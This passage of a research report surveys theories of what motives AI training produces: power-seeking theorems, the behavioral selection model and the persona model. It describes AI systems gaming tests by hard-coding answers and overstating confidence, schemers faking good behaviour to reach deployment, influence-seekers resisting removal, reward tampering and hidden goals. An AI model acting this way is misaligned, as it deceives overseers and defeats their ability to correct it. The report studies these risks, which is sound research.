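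Turner's more recent objection is to the idea that danger lies in the space of plans itself, whatever the AI is like. Rob Bensinger, who defends that idea, imagines drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the plans that would achieve some superhuman technological feat. He thinks carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. Turner answers that weighting plans by length already assumes something about how an AI chooses. In his view, the world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent must sacrifice for safety, but an AI that is averse to lying will still choose differently from one that hates people.

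### Three strengths of convergence

Tarsney studies decision trees rather than reinforcement learning. In a decision tree, an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. Each position in the tree offers a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he represents ignorance of its goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw must treat every rearrangement of the utilities as equally likely, must not rule out any goal, and must almost never yield an agent that is indifferent to everything.

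He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent chooses between two positions, one of which ranks as more powerful. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. The claim must hold for every permitted way of drawing utilities. The result depends on what "more powerful" means:

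| A position counts as more powerful if it offers | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and some more | Weak |
| A range that extends beyond such a copy in every direction | Strict |

The guarantee in the third row is only weak, because the extra lotteries might appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway.

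The first two rows support some of the informal claims. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which should lead to roughly the same lottery as its destruction would, so survival keeps that lottery available and adds others. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it. More money or computing power may help with whatever an agent wants, though Tarsney considers this a larger idealisation. But in most real choices, each option closes off something that another would leave open, so neither of the first two rows applies.

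Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions while remaining something that random agents tend to pursue. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving an equal chance of each of the other three. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, with utility 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets an expected utility of 1 by eliminating the bad outcome and only ⅚ by boosting a good one. A hard-to-please agent, with utility 1 for a single outcome and 0 for the rest, gets ⅓ by eliminating and ½ by boosting. Which position agents tend to prefer therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and someone who knows nothing about agents' goals can't tell which is.

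Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of taking control of the world than about one among many competitors, for which seeking power would be risky and use up resources. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no expected utility maximiser would prefer another position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the lotteries available to an agent make only small differences to its expected utility.

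### What agents will actually pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophic risk from AI conflates three claims. The first is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim that these agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

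He illustrates the gap with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents usually care about several things at once. Most people who seek some money or influence don't want to rule the world.

Thorstad then argues that the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't support the strong claim. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would be trying. An agent could also keep its options open to help people or save whales. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, since it could leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

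Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, so teaching AIs about Dreamland would solve the problem. But a sophisticated agent would presumably notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and wouldn't be tempted by their number. In that case, Thorstad argues, we can't infer from the number of states that agents will avoid shutdown either.

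Thorstad's last objection is to the theorem's use of permutations. An agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what other arrangements of those values would favour. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Someone else could have the opposite preferences, and if blackmail and murder are added to the list of crimes, most rearrangements of his preferences favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one as a result. The rearrangements matter only if an agent could easily have ended up with them, and the theorem contains no model of how agents acquire values.

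### How much of the case survives

The objection to permutations is right about the theorem. It raises the same problem as the table of uneven rewards, where the answer depended on which distributions were likely. The Dreamland objection is less damaging, because the case for survival doesn't have to depend on counting states. Tarsney, replying to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, starts with a notion of power that depends only on whether one set of options contains another. An agent that can enter Dreamland tomorrow loses little by staying outside today, and it gives up its other options only if it enters.

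The gap between usefulness and pursuit is harder to close. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to near-absolute power, 0 to a failed attempt to get it, and q to its prospects if it makes no attempt. Suppose also that disempowering people would cost it c, because it cares about them or about the rules. An attempt with probability p of success is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − c) > q

With q = 0.5 and c = 0, the agent makes the attempt if its chance of success is above 50%. If c = 0.4, it needs a chance above 83%. If c is 0.5 or more, it never tries, even when success is certain.

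Thorstad's refusal to rob banks is an example of a large c. People who expect power-seeking by default think c would be close to zero for most unintended goals, and they appeal to orthogonality to argue that intelligence alone wouldn't raise it. Tarsney similarly argues that an agent might dislike seeking power, but that if people know nothing about its preferences, it is equally likely to be drawn to power. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry.

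But people know something about what developers put into AI systems. Thorstad thinks that systems trained on a vast range of human text will learn enough about morality to avoid extreme mistakes. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer shows that it understood the problem, but is weak evidence of how a model would act. In the trading-ship experiment, a model kept endorsing its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following it.

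An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would all go along if anyone suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. Whether an AI's power threatens people therefore depends on its final goals, as well as on what people could do to stop it.

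If training produces agents that care strongly about long-run outcomes, give little weight to human control and have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, power-seeking is likely across many different goals. But instrumental convergence doesn't show how many training recipes produce such agents.

### Selection theorems

Another line of research concerns which internal structures training would favour, whatever the agent's final goals. In 2021 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems", results about the kinds of agent that a process such as natural selection, machine learning or market competition will favour across a wide range of environments. He wants to know, for example, what form a goal takes inside an agent, whether the agent has a model of the world, and how the two connect.

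The best-known arguments for expecting training to produce agents that act like expected-utility maximisers rely on coherence theorems. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can sell this person three swaps that end with the original drink, leaving them three pennies poorer. Under suitable assumptions, an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. If training removes agents that waste resources, the remaining agents should behave roughly this way.

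The theorems apply only if there is something like money that the agent doesn't value for its own sake, since a person who enjoys swapping drinks hasn't wasted anything by swapping them. Many also assume that the agent has no internal state that affects its choices. Financial markets violate this assumption. They are hard to exploit, yet no single utility function describes them, and Wentworth suggests that a committee of agents with different utilities is a better model. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation in his own proofs but doubts that optimisation pressure alone guarantees it.

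The Kelly criterion, a gambling rule, shows how selection can shape behaviour without shaping goals. Suppose investors bet repeatedly, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Those who stake 20% of their wealth on heads each time maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which grows by about 2% per bet in the long run. Those who stake 60% have a higher expected wealth after any one bet, but lose about 8% per bet in the long run. After many rounds, the cautious investors hold most of the money. An observer could predict how the richest investors bet, but not what they planned to buy.

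### Why capable agents need to predict

Classical results in control theory show that an agent can act optimally by using a model of its environment, but not that it must have one. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that good average performance across a suitable family of tasks requires an agent to carry predictive information. Unlike Turner and colleagues' original theorem, the result doesn't assume optimal behaviour, and it also allows the agent to act partly at random.

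The tasks work like bets. An agent must try some action n times from a given state, and before starting it commits to one of two predictions: that the action will lead to a particular next state at most k times, or that it will do so more than k times. It succeeds if it completes the attempts and its prediction comes true. Nayebi measures performance by regret, the fraction of the best achievable success probability that the agent loses. If the better bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w, then

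regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m)

Suppose the better bet wins 75% of the time, so that m = ¼. Regret is then two-thirds of w, so an agent with a regret of 5% can choose the wrong bet at most 7.5% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore usually choose correctly when one bet is much better than the other.

An observer can estimate the probability from the agent's choices alone by varying k and finding where its prediction switches. If an action leads to the state in question 70% of the time and the agent tries it 100 times, an agent that bets perfectly will predict "more than k" for every threshold from 0 to 69 and "at most k" from 70 upward. The switch between 69 and 70 gives an estimate of 69.5%. Nayebi's estimator does this for every state, action and next state, and also works for agents that bet imperfectly. Its guaranteed accuracy improves as average regret falls and the number of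 attempts grows. With a single attempt per task, an agent doesn't need an accurate model, because rough guesses are good enough.

An agent that can't see the whole state of its environment may need memory to tell situations apart. Two corridors, for example, might look identical but lead to different places. If the tasks include enough clear-cut bets on what lies ahead, an agent with low regret must distinguish the corridors by remembering how it got there. Nayebi proves bounds on how often an agent's memory can merge histories that call for different predictions. He also shows that a mixture of tasks from different regimes, or sets of conditions, favours an internal variable that tracks which regime the agent is in.

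In this report's terms, predictive state is generic for any class of recipes that reliably produces low regret on tasks of this kind. That is a demanding condition, and the proof doesn't show that gradient descent will meet it. The proof also doesn't cover distinctions that the tasks never test. The knowledge it guarantees may be spread throughout a network, with no separate part that engineers could identify as a world model.

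This proof shouldn't be combined directly with the theorems on power. Those theorems depend on choices that can't be undone, but in the version of the proof where the agent sees everything, Nayebi assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown. Also, having a model of what would happen after shutdown doesn't give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

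The proof also doesn't determine what an agent's goals are, because each task comes with its own goal and the agent only has to perform well on it. An agent could perform well because it wants to help, because it wants reward, or because it is hiding other goals until it can act on them. In each case, it needs to predict what its actions will do. Nayebi shows that, under further assumptions about how efficiently they store information, two agents whose regret shrinks toward zero must draw the same distinctions between situations wherever those distinctions matter to the tasks. The two agents could still have different goals, just as a doctor and a poisoner might agree about what every drug does but choose different ones for the same patient.

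## The view that training produces whatever gets rewarded

An agent's good performance doesn't tell us exactly what its goals are, but it rules some out. An AI that cared only about writing sonnets would do badly at coding tasks, and training on such tasks would weaken its interest in sonnets. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) build a general theory on this point. They expect an AI to end up with motives that make it behave in ways that lead training to strengthen those motives.

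The theory starts from cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the AI that affect its actions. For example, a circuit might make a robot more likely to reach for rubbish when it sees some. A pattern has a lot of influence if, in many contexts, the AI would act quite differently without it. A motivation is a pattern that pushes the AI toward actions it expects to bring about some outcome. The outcome can be as simple as having a closing bracket after every opening one. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to summarise how an AI behaves, and don't claim that its network has a separate part for each one.

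### A causal graph for a coding agent

Their main example is an agent that learns to code through reinforcement learning. On each task, or episode, its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the work. They draw the consequences of the agent's actions as a graph, which in outline looks like this:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-run effects

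The training algorithm strengthens the patterns responsible for rewarded actions, so those patterns gain influence over the AI's behavior. Deployment, when the AI does real work, could have almost any long-run effect, such as a world with more paperclips.

One can judge how strongly training favours a motive by finding what the agent wants on the graph and asking whether pursuing it would increase the motive's influence. An agent that wants to pass tests increases that motive's influence by passing them. An agent that wants to make paperclips decades from now, and understands its situation, will also pass tests, because it must be deployed before it can make any.

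Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent wants a high number in the log files, which record rewards but have no effect on training. If it can edit the files, doing so won't cause training to strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to earn real reward, so training strengthens the motive.

To compare motives, suppose a task has ten tests, two of which reject correct code. The reward model gives up to 5 points, including 1 for sounding more confident than the work justifies.

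| What the agent wants | What it does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does what the user asked | Passes the 8 sound tests and reports the 2 wrong ones | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Passed tests | Also hard-codes answers to the wrong tests | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| Reward | Hard-codes the answers and overstates its confidence | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Paperclips in the long run | The same, in order to reach deployment | 10 + 5 = 15 |
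| Passed tests and impressed reviewers, suitably balanced | The same | 10 + 5 = 15 |

Mallen and Shlegeris call a motive maximally fit if no other motive would gain more influence. The last three rows are examples of the three kinds they identify: fitness-seekers, schemers, and mixtures of narrower motives.

### Fitness-seekers

A reward-seeker is the best-known fitness-seeker, but Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) that several close relatives are about as plausible. An AI might care only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones discounted by a factor γ:

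Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

An AI might care only about the reward credited to its current action, rather than the reward for the whole episode. Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of an episode, so every action gets the same credit and both motivations lead to the same behavior. The behavior can differ when separate actions get separate feedback. An AI that cares about one action at a time might be safer, because it could hardly take over the world in a single action and would have less reason to coordinate its actions.

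Another related kind of AI wants influence in deployment for its own sake. Mallen suggests that developers could tell it apart from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless in an isolated setting. A reward-seeker that believes the offer will accept, even though it knows the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker will refuse, because it could lose its place in deployment if it accepts.

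It is less clear how a reward-seeker would behave once nobody is calculating rewards. Developers might keep training it during deployment, so that nothing changes from its point of view. If they don't, it might keep seeking reward in case it is still being trained. Mallen and Shlegeris think fitness-seekers are somewhat likely to keep following local incentives, which would make them easier to control than schemers. This is less reassuring for influence-seekers, which would have a reason to permanently prevent their own removal if they could.

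Fitness-seeking has the advantage of simplicity. A single goal covers every task, and the AI needn't work out why that goal is worth pursuing.

### Schemers

A schemer's goal is among the long-run effects at the far end of the graph. Mallen and Shlegeris expect schemers to seek lasting power in deployment whatever their goal is, because of instrumental convergence. A schemer's goal is as general across tasks as a fitness-seeker's. Many long-term goals would lead to scheming, though researchers dispute how much the number of such goals matters.

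A schemer also needs reasoning that a fitness-seeker doesn't. It has to pursue reward because doing so serves its real goal, and stop when it no longer does. If it never has reason to stop during training, the circuitry for stopping may gradually disappear, leaving an AI that wants reward or influence for its own sake.

Schemers may not be quite maximally fit either. They have reasons to copy themselves to outside computers, do poor work on safety research or make deals with developers, all of which could reduce their influence. A schemer might also mistake a trap for a real chance to attack. A schemer also doesn't need to have the same goal in every context. Mallen and Shlegeris point to Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model that rarely schemed. When it did, it seemed to act for animal welfare in some contexts and to avoid long-run harm in others.

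### Mixtures of narrower motives

An AI can also earn full reward through a patchwork of motives, which Mallen and Shlegeris call a kludge. Some of these motives rarely matter, such as a desire to pass incorrect tests, which has no effect when the tests are correct. Others apply only in certain contexts. Anthropic researchers found that one experimental model was motivated to cheat on coding tasks but behaved well in chat.

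A motive that applies only in a narrow context has to correlate with reward only there, so many more motives qualify, including fixed rules and rote habits that aren't aimed at any outcome. It is hard to predict in general what an AI with a mixture of such motives would do in deployment. Some mixtures would lead it to seize power given the chance, while others would lead it to behave much as it did in training.

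Mixtures are more likely when training uses only a few kinds of reward. They may also have a speed advantage, because following a habit takes less computation than working out how to get reward.

### Why intended motives lose ground

In the table, the agent with the motivations its developers intended earns 12 points and its rivals earn 15, a difference that arises only on flawed tasks. If one task in fifty has these flaws, the average shortfall is 0.06 points per task. That is small, but it always favors the rivals, and Mallen and Shlegeris expect good rewards to become harder to design as companies train AI on more difficult work.

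Lower fitness doesn't rule out the intended motives. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their theory to Bayesian inference, which multiplies a candidate's prior by its fit, so a high enough prior can outweigh a poor fit. Training also stops well short of behaviour that maximises reward. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. An AI with mostly good motives could also pick up a few bad habits that earn the reward it would otherwise miss.

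Developers can narrow the difference by improving the reward or by changing what they ask for. In inoculation prompting, they tell the AI during training that exploiting the tests is fine. An AI that follows instructions can then earn all 15 points, so training no longer discourages following instructions. Højmark and colleagues note that this only partly works and that models can still generalise from such training in unwanted ways.

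A flawed reward might also change an AI's beliefs without changing its motives. An AI that loses points because the tests are wrong might conclude that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would earn the same reward as an AI that cheats, but unlike that AI, it would stop hard-coding answers if the developers convinced it that they didn't want this.

In theory, developers could choose an intended motive that training favors as strongly as any other, by aiming for an AI that wants its own conduct in deployment to be good. Like a schemer, such an AI would do whatever training rewarded in order to preserve its values. Mallen would still worry about it because it would resist correction.

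### Reward as a sculptor of habits

Turner, whose power-seeking theorems came up earlier, argued in his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" that reinforcement learning need not produce an agent that wants reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without the reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the computations that are active in the robot's network at the time, which concern rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular motive to press it. It might even have a reason not to, since pressing the button repeatedly would make it care about buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

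Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Training in the coin game, for example, favoured going to the end of the level.

He also does not think the question is settled by theorems that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward, because those theorems assume that the agent tries everything. If they applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for cocaine, provided the drug was rewarding enough.

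Turner's argument concerns a common family of methods that adjust a policy directly. He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is.

The behavioral selection model can describe Turner's robot. "When you see rubbish, reach for it" is a motive whose object is an action, at the start of the graph, and a set of such habits that earns full reward is a mixture of motives. But as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, one can describe any AI as a mixture of motives, each aimed at whatever the AI does in some context. To predict anything about mixtures, the model therefore needs further assumptions about which ones are likely.

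Turner's emphasis on the order of learning is harder to fit into the model. In his account, each update builds on the network's existing computations. An AI punished early in training for a crude cheat might never try a subtle version that would have been rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the solution an AI learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try first. Mallen and Shlegeris accept that their graph would be of little help if motives form mainly in this way, because it shows a typical episode and leaves out the history.

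Turner has since given up one of his arguments, which assumed that an agent would have no thoughts about reward for early training to strengthen. He gave it up because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He argues that hard-coding the answers to tests isn't evidence against his view, because it is an unintended way of completing the task and doesn't show that the AI values the reward signal.

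### When varied training favours general motives

An AI with separate habits for Python, essays and algebra has no habit for a new kind of task, but it may still understand how the developers will grade its work. If so, training will strengthen any tendency to act on that understanding, and will strengthen it again on the next unfamiliar task. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to the way language models learn general patterns of text as well as memorising particular passages.

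*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the idea into a mathematical model. Suppose an AI reasons about reward in a share p of its attempts at a task, and earns s on average when it does and l when it doesn't. Its expected reward is

R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

If training adjusts the log-odds of p, ln(p/(1 − p)), in whichever direction raises R, the strength of the push is proportional to

p × (1 − p) × (s − l)

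Because of the factor p, the push is weak as long as the AI rarely reasons about reward, however much reward that reasoning brings. The push disappears if the AI's ordinary habits improve until l equals s. Reward-seeking therefore has to spread before that happens.

Training in varied environments favors reasoning about reward if that reasoning carries over from one environment to the next while ordinary habits don't, because the pushes toward it then add up. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the AI starts out reasoning about reward in 1 attempt in 1,000. Each environment adds 100 units of push (the size of the training steps times s − l, summed over training) before the habits learned there catch up.

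| Training environments | Final share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 11 | 99% |

The change is abrupt because each increase in p makes the next push stronger. If the AI started at 1 attempt in 10,000, it would need about 100 environments. In the fuller simulations in *Physics of RL*, a smaller starting share also requires more varied training before reward-seeking dominates.

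The post calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic, including that every attempt is one of just two kinds. Varied tasks would do little to favor reward-seeking if thinking about the grader gave no advantage, if ordinary habits formed very quickly, or if those habits carried over to new tasks as well as reward-seeking does. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and it isn't a form of reward-seeking. Training can also be less varied than it looks. A company might set thousands of tasks but score them with a handful of reward functions, so one motive per function could be enough.

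Like reward-seeking, following instructions is a general motive. Training on varied tasks makes piecemeal habits less likely, but it favours reward-seeking over good intentions only if the reward is flawed often enough that thinking about the grader helps the model score higher.

### Evidence from training runs

The o3 snapshots that broke promises to satisfy the grader also followed its preferences on trivial matters. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of four snapshots on documents describing, for example, a grader that prefers single quotation marks and company leaders who prefer double ones, or the reverse. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late snapshots sided with the grader more often than the early ones did. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little over the training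 run.

Reward-seeking clearly increased on short Python problems and on the promise-breaking task, but the evidence was mixed on two other evaluations. Højmark and colleagues had expected reward-seeking to depend on context, but they don't know why it grew less on those two.

Habits that ignore the grader can't easily explain these results, because such habits wouldn't change with the AI's beliefs about the grader. But the results don't show which kind of motive is responsible, since a reward-seeker, a schemer, and an AI with mixed motives that include some concern for the grader's opinion would all respond to those beliefs. The results are also consistent with Turner's prediction, because an AI can use a grader's tastes as a guide to doing well without valuing the reward signal for its own sake.

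In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen observes that current models hard-code tests, train on test data and play down problems in their work. He thinks this behavior increasingly resembles fitness-seeking, though still somewhat incoherently. In a May 2026 clarification of the original theory, he warns against inferring a motive from cheating alone. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as its options grew, perhaps including a takeover, but an AI with a few cheating habits probably wouldn't pursue such unfamiliar strategies competently.

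### Selection by developers

In the simple graph, a company trains an AI and then deploys it. In practice, developers test the AI before deployment and retrain it if they dislike what they see, so their opinion of it also affects which motives reach deployment. A strict reward-seeker is then no longer maximally fit, because an honest test could expose it. This helps intended motives, but it also helps influence-seekers and schemers, which want to pass inspection.

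Mallen worries that developers under competitive pressure might train away each kind of misconduct they notice, and so gradually select for AIs whose misconduct they can't notice. He thinks keeping some tests separate from training isn't enough to prevent this, because other changes to training can still make an AI better at gaming tests or more inclined to avoid notice. And if every new model failed the separate tests, developers would have to choose between delaying release and deploying an AI they knew was misaligned. The motives that training produces by default therefore depend partly on how well developers can inspect an AI and on what they do when it fails.

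### What selection leaves open

All three kinds of motive can earn full reward, so which one appears depends on the prior, a term Mallen and Shlegeris use to cover every influence except selection on behaviour. Anders Woodruff and Mallen give an example in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026). Pretraining text often refers to an AI as a single individual with a model name, so an AI might start out wanting reward for every copy of itself, and keep wanting it if reinforcement learning selects only weakly against this.

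One commenter on the original post argued that the first dangerous AIs would probably be far from optimal, so the prior deserves more study than the list of maximally fit motives. The commenter also thought the theory gave too little weight to text-based methods, in which developers train an AI on documents about its values or on examples it has written itself. Mallen replied that the graph covers any cause of influence, not just reward. For example, a motive could gain influence by shaping text the AI writes for its own later training. This reply works better for text the AI writes than for documents people write, which can change the AI's motives without the AI doing anything. The reply also makes the theory harder to use, because the fittest motive is no longer simply the one that earns the most reward.

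Oliver Habryka recommended the post to readers of the forum LessWrong but noted a larger omission. The post leaves out reflection, in which an AI thinks about its own motives and perhaps revises them. Habryka expects reflection to be among the main influences on what powerful AIs want, and Mallen agreed in his May 2026 clarification that it might even be the dominant one.

A reward-seeker could have a practical reason to reflect if it saw overwhelming evidence that it was in deployment and that nobody would ever score its work. It might fall back on other drives, or it might start to consider what it really wants. Mallen thinks the outcome of that reflection would be hard to predict, but he suspects that long-term goals would tend to win, even if they started out weak. An AI with long-term goals has strong reason to preserve them and recruit help, while an AI that wants only its current reward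 has little reason to preserve that desire.

A goal that arose in one copy of an AI could then spread to others through shared memory files, messages or further training. Mallen's example of a character trait spreading this way is the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X. He compares this with the way culture, as well as natural selection, strongly shapes people's motives.

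Much of this remains speculative. In his clarification, Mallen noted that current AIs tend to stop working well during very long tasks, which limits how far such a process could go. If later systems overcome this, their motives at the end of training may not reliably indicate their motives after months of work. He recommends that developers keep auditing them throughout deployment.

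## The view that AI assistants inherit human-like characters

Reward alone doesn't determine an AI's motives, so the starting point for reinforcement learning also matters. For a language model, that starting point is a network pretrained on human writing. According to Marks and colleagues' persona selection model, this network can already simulate many characters, and post-training (the stages after pretraining) refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to.

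### From simulator to assistant

Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the basic idea, which several writers had discussed since 2022. One, the pseudonymous Janus, described pretrained models as simulators. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarises a simulator as a system that can run any character latent in its training data but has no particular identity of its own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed this view in 2023.

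A pretrained network can already work as a crude assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues gave one a document with fourteen sample conversations of an assistant being helpful, followed by a user's request. The network continued the document, and the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Post-training makes such replies better and removes the need for samples. The network is still predicting what a certain character would write next, according to the persona view.

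Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the Assistant from the network that simulates it. People can discuss what Hamlet wants without thinking he is real. Similarly, the Assistant can have goals and beliefs as a character does, whether or not the network has any of its own.

### What sort of character would give this answer?

To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would respond to that prompt in that way. Training on the response should make the Assistant more like that character. If h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, x is a prompt and y is the response, the idea in symbols is

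P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

This again multiplies the prior by the fit, but fit now means how likely such a character would be to give the response, rather than how much reward it earns.

Suppose developers want the Assistant to keep its system prompt, the instructions it receives before a conversation, confidential. They could train it to deny having a system prompt or to say that it can't share the prompt. Using invented numbers, suppose the Assistant starts with a 95% chance of being an honest character and a 5% chance of being a casual liar.

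| Reply used in training | Honest character would give it | Casual liar would give it | Chance of a casual liar afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have no system prompt" | 1% | 50% | 72% |
| "I can't share my system prompt" | 60% | 30% | 3% |

Both replies protect the secret, but the first is evidence of a character who lies. Marks and colleagues recommend the second for this reason.

The rule also covers statements about the Assistant. Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training data contained no demonstrations of this. The rule may also explain emergent misalignment, because someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways.

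Post-training leaves a range of possible Assistant characters, which the conversation then narrows. It can also add skills that no character in the pretraining text had, such as using the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools. A commenter asked why training would be able to add new skills but not new propensities. This matters because the theory's predictions about motives depend on post-training mostly staying within the range of characters learned in pretraining.

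### Behaviour that nobody seems to have trained

Marks and colleagues think AI assistants sometimes talk as if they were human because the network draws on human characters when it simulates the Assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

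The sugar answer is weak evidence, since nearly everyone who writes about human evolution uses "our", and a network could copy the wording without modelling a character. The mention of a laptop could have a different cause, since training may have rewarded answers that seemed to have been checked. It is harder to see why training would have rewarded mentioning a blazer.

AI assistants also express emotions. Claude models express distress when users keep asking for harmful content, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such language. But Anthropic does train Claude to be warm and empathetic, which could produce emotional language as a side effect. Gemini's panic is better evidence for the persona view. It coincided with worse reasoning and decisions, so training is unlikely to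 have rewarded it.

In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned how to hide this goal. Nothing in Claude's training would plausibly have rewarded that goal, but it is a standard example in discussions of AI takeover. However, the opening sentence already implied a secret goal, and any good predictor of text might have supplied a famous one. The test is evidence that the network can produce a stock AI villain, but not that the Assistant has this goal in ordinary use. G. and Lindsey warn that a model given an opening it wouldn't have written is in an unfamiliar state and may not behave naturally.

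Some AI behaviour doesn't look human. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then affirmed it in the same reply. Marks and colleagues attribute such failures to the network's limits. Similarly, a character in a novel might say that water boils at 50°C only because the author believes it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its supporters can count human-like behaviour as evidence and blame strange behaviour on the network's limits.

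*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose different goals to practise than human participants did. Limited ability is a less obvious explanation for this result. Telling the models to act as human participants did little to make their choices more human, so the result is also hard to explain by saying that the Assistant is an AI character with no reason to choose as a person would. The differences remained when the researchers replaced the names of goals and actions with meaningless words. A network may therefore not choose goals as a person would, even if it can write convincingly as one.

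Another commenter complained that, for most of the evidence, the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well, and asked for surprising predictions made in advance. One of the post's authors defended the evidence from training experiments and from inside the networks, but acknowledged that the behavioural evidence was trickier.

### The same features for the Assistant and for fictional people

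Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a network's activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "panic" feature was active both in stories about panicking people and when the Assistant was threatened with shutdown. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts was active both in stories about characters who hide their feelings and when the Assistant failed to reveal something it knew.

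A feature that is active both in frightening stories and in conversations about shutdown might represent their shared subject matter rather than the Assistant's own state. Experiments that change a feature's activity are more informative. When researchers increased the activity of features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm, the Assistant displayed those traits.

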